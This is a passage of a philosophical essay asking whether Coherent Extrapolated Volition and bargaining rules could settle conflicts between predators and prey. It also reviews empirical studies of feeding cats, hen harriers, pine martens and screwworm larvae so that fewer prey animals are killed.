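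The case of infants shows a deeper difficulty, because infants are wantons on Frankfurt's view. Yudkowsky worries that an infant's mind, extrapolated by itself, might become more capable without turning into an ordinary adult, because genes and parents set it on the course to adulthood. He thinks most people would want to keep infants on that course, and suggests that humanity might require a six-year-old to grow to eighteen before deciding what to become next. But he allows that a future civilization might see nothing wrong with letting infants go their own way.

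An infant's normal growth suggests which adult to consult about what it would want. A lion cub's genes and parents also guide its growth, but it grows into an adult that eats gazelles and cannot judge its own desires. We would have to find a lion that can judge its desires some other way.

### How far to extrapolate a lion

Yudkowsky's measure of distance depends on explaining the result to the being's present self. We cannot explain anything to a lion in words, but we can test a short extrapolation by giving the lion the missing information. To test the prediction that it would go to the waterhole if it knew a gazelle was there, we can let it smell the gazelle and see whether it goes. The lion with this knowledge is still clearly the same animal, and it still wants to eat the gazelle.

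To get a lion that would spare the gazelle, we would also have to give it an understanding that gazelles can suffer, the ability to compare its own desires, and some standard for judging them. A designer who gave it concern for all animals might make it merciful, while one who gave it pride in its skill might make it a more dedicated hunter. Both designers could claim to have found what the lion would want on reflection, and we could not test either claim by showing the present lion anything.

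The lion therefore remains a predator after a short extrapolation, and if we extrapolate much further, we may be describing what a different creature wants. We might hope that an intermediate extrapolation would leave the lion recognizably itself but no longer wanting to hunt. Moret's discussion of identity offers some support for this.

He is replying to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argued that CEV would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version of it. Moret answers that the upgrades apply only to models, so they need not change anyone. He also argues that even if people did enhance actual animals, the animals could survive. On one account of identity, an animal continues to exist as long as its body keeps its life processes going. On another, its mind must continue. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, Moret lists conditions under which a greatly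 enhanced mind would do so:

- The change is gradual and adds abilities without removing old ones.
- The animal goes on using its old abilities from time to time.
- It keeps its memories, many of its basic desires and many of its relationships.
- The process does not reduce its control over its own life.

We can't use the bodily account to judge whether the model represents the lion, because the model has no living body. The conditions for a continuing mind are more useful, but they weaken the hope of a lion that no longer hunts. Hunting is one of a lion's main abilities and wanting meat is one of its basic desires, so the easiest way to meet the conditions is to keep both.

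The conditions require the lion to keep many of its desires, but not all of them. A lion that remembered its past, stayed with its pride and stalked for play, but no longer wanted to kill, might well be the same lion. But we would still have to explain why the extrapolation removed the desire to kill and kept the desire to play. Unlike Fred, whose own wish is our reason for removing his hatred, the lion has expressed no wish to change.

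Being the same individual is also not enough to speak for one's earlier self. A woman who loved ham as a child may now be a vegetarian, but her present view does not show that the child's volition was against eating ham. We would need to know whether she changed because she learned something the child would have cared about or because she copied vegetarian friends. We can often find this out with a child by asking her what she thinks of the reasons, but with a lion we would be asking the altered creature we had made.

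Moret's answer therefore makes it plausible that a lion could survive becoming much wiser, but it does not show that the wiser lion wants what the present lion would want under better conditions.

The rule Yudkowsky first proposed gives our distant future selves more power to forbid things than to demand them. In his example, those selves would probably value cheesecake very highly, for reasons we cannot grasp. He says this is a poor reason to make people eat more cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

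The rule works badly for the lion. If the lion's distant, merciful extrapolated self could only forbid things, it might forbid hunting, and the present lion would starve. Forbidding something is the cautious choice when the being can safely do without it, but a lion can do without gazelles only if it has something else to eat.

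## What an extrapolating system does with the conflict that remains

Suppose a system has extrapolated what a lion and a gazelle want as far as it can without turning them into different animals. The lion still wants to eat the gazelle, and the gazelle still wants to live. This is a residual conflict, one that remains after extrapolation, and the system needs a rule for dealing with it.

To compare the possible rules, suppose the starving lion has one gazelle in reach and a hunt would succeed with probability 0.3. The chase also tires both animals and may injure them, whoever wins. Suppose this is as bad for each animal as a 0.1 lower chance of living. A hunt is then worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the lion and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the gazelle.

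### Leaving the hunt alone

Yudkowsky's main rule is that the system should act only where volitions agree. Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, he wants it to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He later explained that "coherent" in the proposal's name means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of a volition, not that a volition is sure to be coherent. Where a person might settle on any of several views, the AI should keep good enough ways forward open and not choose between them.

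Leaving options open works well for pizza toppings, because people who disagree can each eat their own pizza. It also works for people who are undecided, since they may decide later. But the lion and the gazelle already have opposed interests. If the system waits, the lion will hunt until it kills the gazelle or starves, and whichever animal dies has no options left.

Doing nothing therefore favours whichever animal is better at hunting or escaping. If the gazelle has a 0.7 chance of escaping each hunt, its chance of surviving five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. An animal that fly larvae are already eating is even worse off, because it cannot run away from them.

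Yudkowsky says that until the AI is irrevocably in motion, its programmers can always refuse to go on, and humanity will be no worse off than before. A system that leaves the hunt alone also makes neither animal worse off than before, but the lion was already hunting the gazelle. Caution may still be a good reason for inaction, since a system that has misread what lions want could do great harm by interfering, but that risk does not make the result of the hunt fair.

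### Whether the gazelle's "no" is a veto

One rule Yudkowsky proposed and then withdrew would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In the hunt, this rule seems to protect the gazelle.

The gazelle objects to being eaten and the lion to starving, but one of these will happen. If a single strong objection were enough to rule out an outcome, the system would have to rule out both.

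We therefore need a reason to put the gazelle's objection above the lion's if we want to give the gazelle a veto. The obvious reason is that the body belongs to the gazelle. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point about people. He worried that an extrapolated majority could override someone's inalienable rights, and wanted each person's view of those rights to apply only to that person.

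Yudkowsky refused to build any rights into the starting procedure. He thought this would amount to taking over the world, and that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would choose a bill of rights for whatever system came next. On this approach, the gazelle would get a veto only if the extrapolated volitions in the base agreed to give it one, which humans might do but a starving lion presumably would not.

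With a veto, the gazelle lives and the lion dies, so the lion's value is 0 and the gazelle's is 1. Someone who believes in rights over one's own body may think this is right, but it gives one party everything.

### Weighing by number and strength

Yudkowsky remarks that a strong preference in 10% of humanity might defeat a weak one in 60%, which suggests another rule, though he gives no formula. A system that multiplied the number of beings by the strength of their preferences would favor the 10% if they cared more than six times as much.

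A lion and a gazelle each have a life at stake, and we would need a common scale to say which of them cares more. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) discusses a similar problem in weighing rival moral theories. One method it mentions sets the worst option to 0 and the best to 1 for every party. For the lion and the gazelle, this produces a tie, but only because it assumes their preferences are equally strong.

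The number of individuals on each side can settle the conflict. As Moret argued, a predator's many victims would outweigh it, but parasites often outnumber their victims. If 200 fly larvae are eating one deer, the deer wins only if its wish is more than 200 times as strong as a single larva's.

The result can also depend on how much the system decides at once. Suppose the lion must catch one of the next ten gazelles to survive the dry season, and each missed meal lowers its chance of surviving by 0.1. If the system judges each hunt separately, the gazelle has 1 at stake and the lion has 0.1, so the system stops all ten hunts and the lion dies. If it judges the season as a whole, it weighs one gazelle's life against one lion's, and the two are tied.

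Newberry and Ord describe a related difficulty. A series of separate decisions can turn out worse by every party's standards than another series would have. A single decision covering everything would avoid this but is too complicated to make in practice.

### Flipping a coin

Arbital considers a helper who can bring two people only one kind of juice. The helper should bring a kind they both like. If there isn't one, the helper should find a juice that one person likes and the other doesn't much care about, and flip a coin or use a similar method to decide who wins. According to Arbital, this is about as helpful as anyone could be.

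A coin flip would give the lion and the gazelle a 0.5 chance each. This is better for the lion than the hunt, which was worth 0.2 to it, but worse for the gazelle, for which the hunt was worth 0.6. If the system flipped a coin whenever a lion met a gazelle, a gazelle's chance of surviving five meetings would be about 3%, compared with 17% if the system left the animals alone.

In the juice example, the helper also looks for a juice that the loser won't mind before flipping the coin, so the most anyone suffers is a dull drink. When the lion hunts the gazelle, no outcome is mild for the loser.

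### A parliament of delegates

Arbital also suggests settling disagreements through a kind of parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Newberry and Ord develop it for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain as if the winning option would be chosen at random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large group of delegates a reason to make concessions to a small one. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates don't know this.

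In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, pasta with clams, and lentil curry. She gives a 40% chance to the view that only human welfare matters, and divides the rest among views against eating pigs, clams or both. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry. Few delegates like it best, but none strongly objects to it.

For CEV, the delegates would represent people. If we add animals, a parliament of one lion and 20 gazelles has 21 delegates. The lion's delegate can bargain with its 1 in 21 chance of winning the lottery, but the only thing the gazelles can offer that would keep the lion alive is a gazelle to eat. Without an option like the lentil curry, each side votes for what it wants, and the gazelles win by 20 to 1 only because there are more of them.

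Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found a worse problem, which arises when a few fanatics sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Because the delegates bargain as if votes were settled by chance, the others must treat this worst punishment as a real possibility, and they will accept a lesser punishment that is certain in order to avoid it. The lesser punishment can also be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

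In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky illustrates the point with an example in which 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, the other 99% expect (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01 from a random draw. They would be slightly better off with a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% can demand everything in return for not making a hell.

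An agent can have such bargaining power without malice. Yudkowsky's note also covers agents who want something else that happens to be terrible for others. Suppose that in a parliament of 99 deer and one fly, the fly has nothing against deer, but its delegate would have larvae eat every deer alive. If that is 100 times as bad for a deer as a good life is good, the sums are the same, and the fly could demand almost anything.

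Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection as more than enough reason not to start negotiations from the prospect of a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV, and that people probably should not have tried to implement it anyway.

There is no simple repair. Cederborg notes that if the delegates stopped bargaining as if votes were settled by chance, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes the parliament's proposers, who wanted to forbid blackmail but had not fully specified how. A ban would not help here, because the fanatics and the fly want what they threaten to do and are not bluffing to get better terms.

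Cederborg's remedy is to ignore a preference about someone unless it expresses concern for their well-being or they would approve of counting it. This rule excludes the lion's wish to eat the gazelle, which gives the gazelle a veto. But it doesn't exclude the lion's wish to survive, because that wish is about the lion itself. When there is nothing else to eat, both wishes require the same outcome, so the result depends on whether the system describes the lion as wanting to eat the gazelle or as wanting to survive. The gazelle's preference can also be described in two ways, as a wish about itself, to live, or as a wish about the lion, that it go without food.

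Arbital describes another safeguard, in case most people turn out to be selfish. If the extrapolated volitions of the people who contributed to the project reject the first result, the system tries again without the parts of people's volitions that, given unchecked power, would not care about anyone else's welfare. This would probably remove the lion's volition. As far as we know, it would remove the gazelle's too, since nothing suggests that an all-powerful gazelle would look after lions.

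### Why a bargain usually exists

The parliament went wrong because of what would happen if its members failed to agree. Political scientists have studied the same problem in disputes between states, which may go to war if they can't agree. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight, given that war harms both sides.

In his example, two parties must divide $100. Either can fight instead, which costs each $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth (0.5 × $100) − $20 = $30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $50 each or $65 and $35.

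Such bargains exist even though the parties want opposite things. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the model describe it as zero-sum bargaining over territory. But fighting over the $100 would cost the parties $40 between them, so any deal that avoids a fight leaves them $40 more to divide.

Fearon gives three reasons why rational parties may fight anyway:

- Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and can gain by exaggerating them. If both parties were sure of winning the $100, each would value fighting at $80 and no split would satisfy them both.
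- One side may be unable to commit itself to a deal, because it would later have a reason to break it.
- The thing in dispute may be impossible to divide. Fearon finds this less convincing, because the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. The parties can divide the chances of getting such a thing by drawing lots, but the loser may fight for it anyway.

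The lion and the gazelle cannot share the gazelle's body or take turns with it, but they could draw lots for it. Left to themselves, they would never keep to the result, because a gazelle that lost would run and a lion that lost would chase it. A powerful system could remove all three obstacles by working out how likely the hunt was to succeed and holding both animals to the draw.

### A bargain over the gazelle's life

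We can use a rule from the mathematician John Nash to find which lottery the animals would agree on. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. Nash's rule picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

The fallback is the hunt, worth 0.2 to the lion and 0.6 to the gazelle, or 0.8 in total. Any lottery over the gazelle's life is worth 1 in total, because one of the animals lives and neither goes through the chase. The animals therefore have a surplus of 0.2 to share. If the lion gains *x*, the gazelle gains 0.2 − *x*, and the product *x*(0.2 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 0.1. They split the surplus equally, so the lion gets 0.3 and the gazelle gets 0.7.

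| Rule | Lion | Gazelle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the hunt alone | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Give the gazelle a veto | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nash bargain | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

The bargain is the only one of these rules that leaves both animals better off than the hunt does, and all of the gain comes from avoiding the chase. The gazelle still dies three times in ten, as often as before, and the lion starves the other seven times.

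A procedure can therefore end the fighting, or settle who gets what, without dissolving the conflict. The conflict would end only if some outcome gave each animal 1, but under every rule in the table, one of them dies. Even if both accepted the lottery beforehand, the loser would be better off if the system drew again.

The bargain also preserves the advantages each animal had in the hunt. If the lion had a 0.6 chance of catching the gazelle, the fallbacks would be 0.5 for the lion and 0.3 for the gazelle, and the lion would get 0.6 from the bargain. If the lion's chance stayed at 0.3 but the gazelle lost 0.3 from the chase instead of 0.1, the fallbacks would be 0.2 and 0.4, and the lion would get 0.4. The gazelle would get worse terms because it had more to lose by running.

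### Whether a fair settlement is enough

A defender of extrapolation could reply that we should expect no more from it than a fair settlement. Its purpose is to find out what beings would want, and a shortage of food or medicine is not a flaw in the method. If Ana and Ben agreed to toss a coin for their single dose, the loser would miss out on something terribly important but would not have been cheated. Arbital's remark about the juice supports this reply, since a helper who has looked for a drink that suits everyone and found none can offer nothing better than a fair choice.

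This is a good answer to the charge that the system has failed. But the conflict remains, and the answer holds only if we know which settlement is fair. The lion does best with the coin and the gazelle with the veto, so their interests also conflict over which rule to use.

A commenter on Arbital's page raises the same difficulty about people. A dictator of the world who wanted to treat everyone decently could redistribute all resources equally or leave them where they were, and people could justifiably object to either. The commenter suggests that if the aim is to avoid a fight, the natural approach is to give each individual enough influence that they have no reason to start one. The Nash bargain meets that standard. The coin and the veto don't, because the gazelle would still have a reason to run under the coin, and the lion would still have a reason to hunt under the veto. But this approach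 gives more to whoever is better at fighting, which many people would not call fair.

We could instead ask which rule the animals would choose if they did not know which of them they would be. If each had an equal chance of being either animal, the hunt would be worth (0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.4 to it, and each of the other rules would be worth 0.5. The animals would agree to end the chase but would have no reason to prefer any one of the veto, the coin and the bargain to the other two.

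The animals' answer would depend on how many lions and gazelles there are. With one lion and the 20 gazelles it would eat in its life, an animal with an equal chance of being any of the 21 would have about a 95% chance of living if the gazelles could veto being eaten, and about a 5% chance if the lion ate them all, so it would choose the veto. If it turned out to be the lion, it would starve under a rule it had good reason to choose, and it would still be better off eating a gazelle.

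## Feeding predators and parasites without victims

Whichever rule the system used to settle the hunt, one animal died, because the starving lion had only the gazelle to eat. If someone brings the lion meat produced without an animal's death, this adds a third outcome to the table, in which both animals live.

| Outcome | Lion | Gazelle |
|---|---|---|
| The lion eats the gazelle | 1 | 0 |
| The lion eats nothing | 0 | 1 |
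| The lion eats a substitute | 1 | 1 |

A *substitute* meets one party's need without using the body or resource that another party also needs. The first two rows each add up to 1 and the new row adds up to 2, so the outcomes are no longer zero-sum. The conflict of interest has also ended, because the same row is best for both animals. The lion still wants to eat and the gazelle still wants to live, and only the feasible set has changed, as when the pharmacist found a second dose for Ana and Ben.

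The new third row also makes it easier to choose a rule. Giving the gazelle a veto no longer starves the lion, and neither animal has a reason to accept a lottery when it can have that row's outcome for certain. Cederborg's rule now gives a clear answer, because the system can satisfy the lion's wish to survive and ignore its wish to eat the gazelle.

Extrapolation plays a small part in feeding predators without victims. It may show that the lion wants food rather than this particular gazelle, just as Follett found that the other reader in the library wanted air rather than that particular window open. Her discovery was enough to settle the disagreement because they could open a window in the next room, but someone would still have to make a substitute for the gazelle.

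### What a lion gets from a kill

Zoo lions live on meat they did not kill, which is good evidence that lions can be fed without hunting. But a lioness may also want to stalk and chase, and she may have cubs to feed. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a good life is worth 1 to her, divided as follows.

| What the lioness gets from killing | Worth to her | Possible substitute |
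|---|---|---|
| Nutrients | 0.8 | Meat grown from cells, or other food with the same nutrients |
| The activity of hunting | 0.1 | Play, or an object to stalk and wrestle |
| Food for her cubs | 0.1 | The same food, if she takes it to them |

If the substitute replaces everything except the hunting, she gets 0.9. She would still do slightly better by killing gazelles, so a conflict remains, but she now has much less at stake than they do.

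This also reduces how much kindness she would need to have under extrapolation. With a substitute worth 0.9, she loses only 0.1, rather than her life, by sparing the 20 gazelles she would otherwise eat. She would prefer the substitute if she gave each gazelle's life more than a two-hundredth of the weight she gave her own, compared with a twentieth when sparing them meant starving.

### Nutrients without prey

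Lions and domestic cats are *obligate carnivores*: in nature, they can get some of the nutrients they need only from other animals. One of these is taurine, which plants hardly contain and cats cannot make in sufficient amounts. *Retinal degeneration associated with taurine deficiency in the cat* (Hayes, Carey and Schmidt 1975) linked a lack of taurine to blindness, and it can also cause heart disease. Cats also need preformed vitamin A, because they cannot make it from plant pigments as people do. They need a steady supply of the amino acid arginine too, without which ammonia builds up in their blood.

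A cat needs certain molecules in a form it can digest and is willing to eat. A mouse's body is one source of them, but none of them has to come from prey. Factories make taurine, for example, and manufacturers routinely add it to cat food.

It is less certain that plant-based foods on sale today meet the need. *Vegan versus meat-based cat food* (Knight, Bauer and Brown, 2023) compared the owner-reported health of 1,369 cats. The cats on vegan food did slightly better on several measures, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only about one cat in eleven ate vegan food, and the owners had chosen the diets. Owners who choose vegan food may also take better care of their cats in other respects, or may go back to meat if a cat falls ill, which would remove the failures from the vegan group. Cats that go outdoors may get taurine from mice. *Nutritional inadequacies in commercial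 vegan foods for dogs and cats* (Zafalon and colleagues, 2020) tested the food instead of asking owners, and found nutritional inadequacies. A carefully supplemented plant-based diet may well keep a cat healthy, but these studies do not establish that it will, and they are even weaker evidence about lions.

Cultured meat avoids some of this uncertainty because it consists of animal cells. Producers take cells from an animal without having to kill it and grow them in a tank of nutrients. Another method is to give yeast or other microbes the genes to make animal proteins by fermentation. Neither product necessarily matches the composition of a whole animal, so a manufacturer might still have to add taurine. Early methods of growing the cells also used serum from the blood of unborn calves, and a food without victims would need a substitute for it.

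Such food went on sale in February 2025, when the British company Meatly began selling dog treats containing cultured chicken at a London pet shop. The limited release showed that a company could make and legally sell cultured meat for pets. It did not test whether a carnivore could live on cultured meat, because the treats were only a snack and dogs can live without meat more easily than cats can.

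### Pearce's lions and Milburn's cats

In his essay *Reprogramming Predators* (BLTC, 2009, last updated 2015), David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to end suffering in all sentient beings, proposes feeding cultured meat to wild predators. He expects this meat to be easier to mass-produce than cultured meat for people, because lions care less about texture than gourmets do. He proposes it alongside larger changes, such as using genetic engineering or brain implants to stop lions from attacking other animals.

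Pearce mentions a Kenyan lioness, Kamunyak, who adopted baby oryxes at least six times between 2002 and 2004. She protected them from leopards and other lions, and sometimes let a mother oryx come and feed her calf. Her behaviour suggests that a lion can sometimes treat a prey animal as something other than food. But Pearce points out that a lion that refused to kill would starve without human help, and so would its cubs. Even his gentler lions therefore need a supply of meat.

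He also suggests that a lion able to understand the harm it did would want to stop, as a civilized human would. We have seen reasons to doubt this, since the lion has no present wish that would lead it to stop. But even a lion that cared nothing for gazelles could eat cultured meat.

In *Just Fodder* (2022), a book on the ethics of feeding animals, the philosopher Josh Milburn argues that people who keep carnivores should look for ways to feed them without killing sentient animals, and he sees cultured meat as a promising option. This proposal is more modest than Pearce's, because owners already decide what their cats eat and nobody has to alter the cats or manage a savannah. Milburn is also more cautious about intervening in the wild. He argued in *Rabbits, Stoats and the Predator Problem* (2015) that even a strong view of animal rights need not require people to protect prey from predators.

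*Sentientist politics gone wild* (Milburn, 2020) discusses the work of the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane, who takes a position between the two. Cochrane thinks people have a duty to help wild animals, but only where the help is likely to be effective and proportionate. He expects any attempt to end predation in the foreseeable future to do more harm than good. He supports smaller interventions, for example where an ecosystem is less sensitive to change or where people have already altered it heavily.

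Researchers have tried feeding predators in gardens with cats and on moors managed for shooting. These trials test whether a predator kills less when it has a good alternative to hunting. They used ordinary meat, so they do not show that predators can be fed without victims.

### Whether a well-fed cat still hunts

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes how the Bronx Zoo responded to a tiger's need to use its predatory abilities. The keepers gave it a large ball on a rope instead of a live gazelle. The ball's weight and resistance simulated the gazelle's, and the tiger seemed satisfied. Nussbaum concludes that what matters for the tiger is exercising its abilities and avoiding frustration, and that it can do both without killing a smaller animal.

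This is a plausible way to separate hunting from killing, but the evidence for it is how one zoo tiger appeared to its keepers, and that tiger had no prey within reach. We would learn more from an animal that could choose between the toy and a real hunt.

Pet cats with access to a garden have that choice. Cecchetti, Crowley and colleagues (2021), in *Provision of High Meat Content Food and Object Play Reduce Predation*, spent 12 weeks following 355 cats that regularly brought home wild animals, in 219 households in southwest England. One group of households gave their cats grain-free food with meat as the main source of protein, and another played with them for at least five minutes a day, using a fishing-rod toy and a toy mouse. Other groups put the cats' usual dry food in a puzzle feeder, which makes a cat work to get the food out, or fitted the cats with a bell or a brightly coloured collar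 cover. A control group changed nothing. The owners counted the prey before and during the treatment.

| Treatment | All prey brought home | Mammals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat-rich food | −36% | −33% | −44% |
| Daily play | −25% | −35% | No clear effect |
| Puzzle feeder | +33% | +49% | No clear effect |
| Collar cover | No clear effect | No clear effect | −42% |
| Bell | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

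The collar cover makes the cat easier for birds to see, so the cat catches fewer of them, but it doesn't change what the cat wants. The food and the play seem to have made the cats less inclined to hunt. If the effects of food and play are independent, a household that used both would see 0.64 × 0.75 = 0.48 of the usual prey, or about half. Cecchetti and colleagues think the effects may be independent but did not test them together.

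The cats hunted even though they had food at home, and better food reduced the number of victims by only about a third. The researchers could not tell which feature of the better food caused the reduction, because it differed from the cats' previous food in several ways. They suggest that some cats hunt to make up for something missing from their diet. If so, the missing ingredient might be a single amino acid or trace nutrient, which a manufacturer could add without using more meat.

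Some substitutes for hunting may lead cats to hunt more. Cats given the puzzle feeder, which made them work for their food, brought home more prey, perhaps because they found it hard to get the food out and went hunting out of hunger or frustration. Play does not always help either. *What the Cat Dragged in*, a study of prey returns in the UK, notes that other research found more predation among cats that played with toys, and suggests that play satisfies the desire to hunt in some cats and sharpens the hunting skills of others.

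Counting the animals that cats bring home also misses most of the killing. *Uncontrolled Outdoor Access for Cats* describes an American study in which cats wore video cameras and brought home only 23% of their prey. This distorts the comparison between treatments if the share brought home differs between them. A cat that likes its new food, for example, might leave more of its kills outside, and its owners would then record fewer victims even if it killed just as many. The trial makes it likely that food and play reduce killing, but it does not show by how much, and it did not measure whether there were more mice and birds afterwards.

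Among households that answered a survey at the end, 76% of those in the play group planned to continue the treatment, compared with 33% of those in the food group. Half of the food group said their cats did not like the wet version. A nutritionally complete substitute will still fail if the predator refuses to eat it.

### Feeding hen harriers on a grouse moor

Hen harriers are birds of prey that nest on the ground in open moorland. They eat mainly small birds and voles, but they also take the chicks of red grouse, which landowners want to keep for paying guests to shoot. Some people illegally kill harriers to protect the grouse. *Diversionary feeding* is an alternative in which people put out food to draw a predator away from prey they want to protect.

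Redpath, Thirgood and Leckie (2001) tested supplementary feeding on Langholm Moor in southwest Scotland in 1998 and 1999, in *Does supplementary feeding reduce predation of red grouse by hen harriers?* After the harriers' eggs hatched, the researchers gave some of the parents extra food and watched what both groups brought to the nest. Parents with extra food brought an average of 0.5 grouse chicks per 100 hours, about 86% fewer than the 3.7 brought by parents without it. According to Conservation Evidence, which summarizes research on conservation methods, observers saw 7 grouse chicks arrive at 14 nests with extra food and 32 at 10 nests without it.

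The parents given extra food did not bring more food to their young overall, so they used at least some of it in place of prey. This suggests that a substitute can also meet a predator's need to feed its young, as long as the parents can carry it to the nest.

But the number of grouse on the moor did not rise. In both years, about ten times as many grouse chicks disappeared as the harriers' hunting could explain, so something else was killing most of them. Feeding the harriers in spring, before the eggs were laid, did not help adult grouse either. Their survival was 78% in areas with food and 74% in areas without it, a difference too small to count as an effect. Redpath and colleagues infer that other birds of prey killed many of the adults.

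A later project on the same moor offered food to all 25 harrier broods between 2008 and 2015. Its staff put dead day-old poultry chicks and rats on posts near the nests each day. *Diversionary feeding and nestling diet of Hen Harriers Circus cyaneus* (Ludwig, McCluskie and colleagues, 2018) covers the diet of 15 of these broods. The provided food made up 44–53% of the young harriers' diet, depending on how the researchers measured it, and grouse chicks made up at most 4%. The harriers took between 34% and 100% fewer grouse chicks each year than the researchers' model predicted for harriers without extra food. These estimates are very uncertain, and the project had no unfed broods to compare at the time.

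*Diversionary feeding and nestling diet of hen harriers*, the Game & Wildlife Conservation Trust's summary of this research, reports that grouse numbers again did not recover enough to make driven shooting profitable. In driven shooting, a line of people flushes the birds towards the shooters. The project had also restarted the usual management of a grouse moor, which includes killing other predators. Bad weather, poor habitat and the remaining predators may have held the grouse back.

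The two Langholm trials therefore show fairly clearly that feeding a predator can save most of the animals it would have taken from one species. The results for the grouse are discouraging, because chicks saved from harriers may die of something else, and the grouse were also being saved so that people could shoot them. A chick that escapes a harrier still benefits if it lives longer or dies less painfully, but autumn grouse counts don't measure this benefit.

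The poultry chicks and rats on the posts resemble the second gazelle in the earlier table, because the harrier and the grouse chick both do well but another animal has died. Hatcheries kill male chicks in large numbers because they do not lay eggs, so the project may have caused few extra deaths among them, but its method still depends on a supply of dead animals. The harriers also kept catching songbirds, which made up between a quarter and just under half of the nestlings' diet. To end the conflict between harriers and their prey, a system would have to replace the songbirds too, and supply food that did not require killing any animal.

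### Pine martens and capercaillie nests

The capercaillie is a very large grouse that nests on the ground in pine forests. The University of Aberdeen's *Feeding technique gives capercaillies 'breeding' room* reports that just over 500 are left in the wild in the UK. Its eggs are eaten by pine martens, a relative of the weasel. The law protects both species, so conservationists would rather not save one by killing the other.

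Bamber, Kortland and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating diversionary feeding as a method to resolve conservation conflicts*, first tested feeding with artificial nests, because real ones were too scarce to disturb. They chose 60 squares of forest in the Scottish Cairngorms, each a kilometre wide, and put a pile of deer meat in half of them, adding about 10 kg every two weeks. They then set out nests containing hens' eggs and a wax egg that would record tooth and bill marks. In the second year, they swapped the fed and unfed squares and set out more nests, for a total of 720.

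The estimated chance that a marten would raid a nest within 28 days fell from 52% to 22%, and badgers also raided fewer nests. A nest's chance of survival rose from about 41% to 74%. The researchers assigned most of the food at random and then switched it, so this is better evidence that feeding reduced predation than the comparison at Langholm between harriers and a model.

In *Empirical evidence that diversionary feeding increases productivity in ground-nesting birds*, Bamber, Sutherland and colleagues (2025) then studied real capercaillies in the same forests over three years. They put cameras at the patches of dry soil where hens bathe in dust, and counted the chicks that came with them. In areas with food, 85% of the hens on camera had chicks, compared with 37% elsewhere. They estimated that hens had an average of 1.90 chicks at the end of the season with feeding and 0.82 without.

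All of this gain came from more hens having a brood. Broods were no larger in the areas with food than in those without, and they shrank by about half over the summer in both. The meat seems to have kept martens and badgers from eating the eggs, but it did not protect the chicks. Goshawks or other predators may have taken some of them. A goshawk appeared only once in the recordings at the feeding stations, so the deer meat is unlikely to have changed what goshawks ate.

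When the researchers put these figures into a model, the capercaillie population shrank by about 10% a year without feeding and grew by about 11% a year with it. This projection assumes that a young capercaillie from an area where predators are fed has the usual chance of surviving to breed. The charity RSPB Scotland reports that capercaillie numbers at its Abernethy reserve have slowly increased over five years, but it has also improved the habitat and reduced disturbance there, so we cannot attribute the whole increase to the meat.

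The experiment on artificial nests used at most about 80 kg of meat per feeding station in a season, roughly the weight of one stag. Land managers were already culling deer to let the forest grow back, so the researchers did not need to have any killed. Even so, the arrangement protects eggs, which presumably cannot suffer, by using meat from deer that could. It is good for the capercaillie as a species, but a model for ending conflicts between individual animals would need to stock the stations with something else, such as cultured venison.

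### Screwworms in a factory

A larva that eats living flesh seems harder to provide for than a cat or a marten, because it cannot leave its host to visit a feeding station. The larvae of the New World screwworm fly, for example, burrow into the flesh of warm-blooded animals and can kill them.

Factory workers already raise enormous numbers of screwworm larvae without living hosts. The larvae grow in trays on an artificial diet, typically dried cattle blood, powdered egg and milk products, with fibre for bulk. If one deer could support 200 larvae, as in the earlier example, a factory that produced 100 million flies a week would need half a million living deer each week without this diet. The larvae don't need living flesh, but their diet still includes the blood of slaughtered cattle.

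These factories exist to eradicate the fly. Workers use radiation to sterilize the insects before they become adults, and aircraft or ground crews release them. A wild female usually mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, she leaves no offspring. With enough sterile males, the wild population dies out.

The United States and Mexico got rid of the screwworm in this way decades ago, but it has returned. Mexico confirmed a case in November 2024, and Texas had the first American cases in decades in June 2026. According to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S., Mexico inaugurate sterile fly plant in Chiapas in cross-border screwworm fight*, the parasite had by then infected more than 30,000 animals in Mexico. These are the factories now involved:

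| Factory | Sterile flies per week | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | About 100 million | Running at capacity |
| Metapa, southern Mexico | Up to 100 million | Opened in the summer, with output still to build up |
| Edinburg, Texas | 100 million at first, later 300 million | Under construction |

The figures for Texas come from Tulsa Today's *New Texas Sterile Fly Facility* (2026), which reported the start of construction in April. Experts told reporters that even with the new Mexican plant, there would be too few flies to eradicate the pest. In September, KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* still left open whether the supply would be enough.

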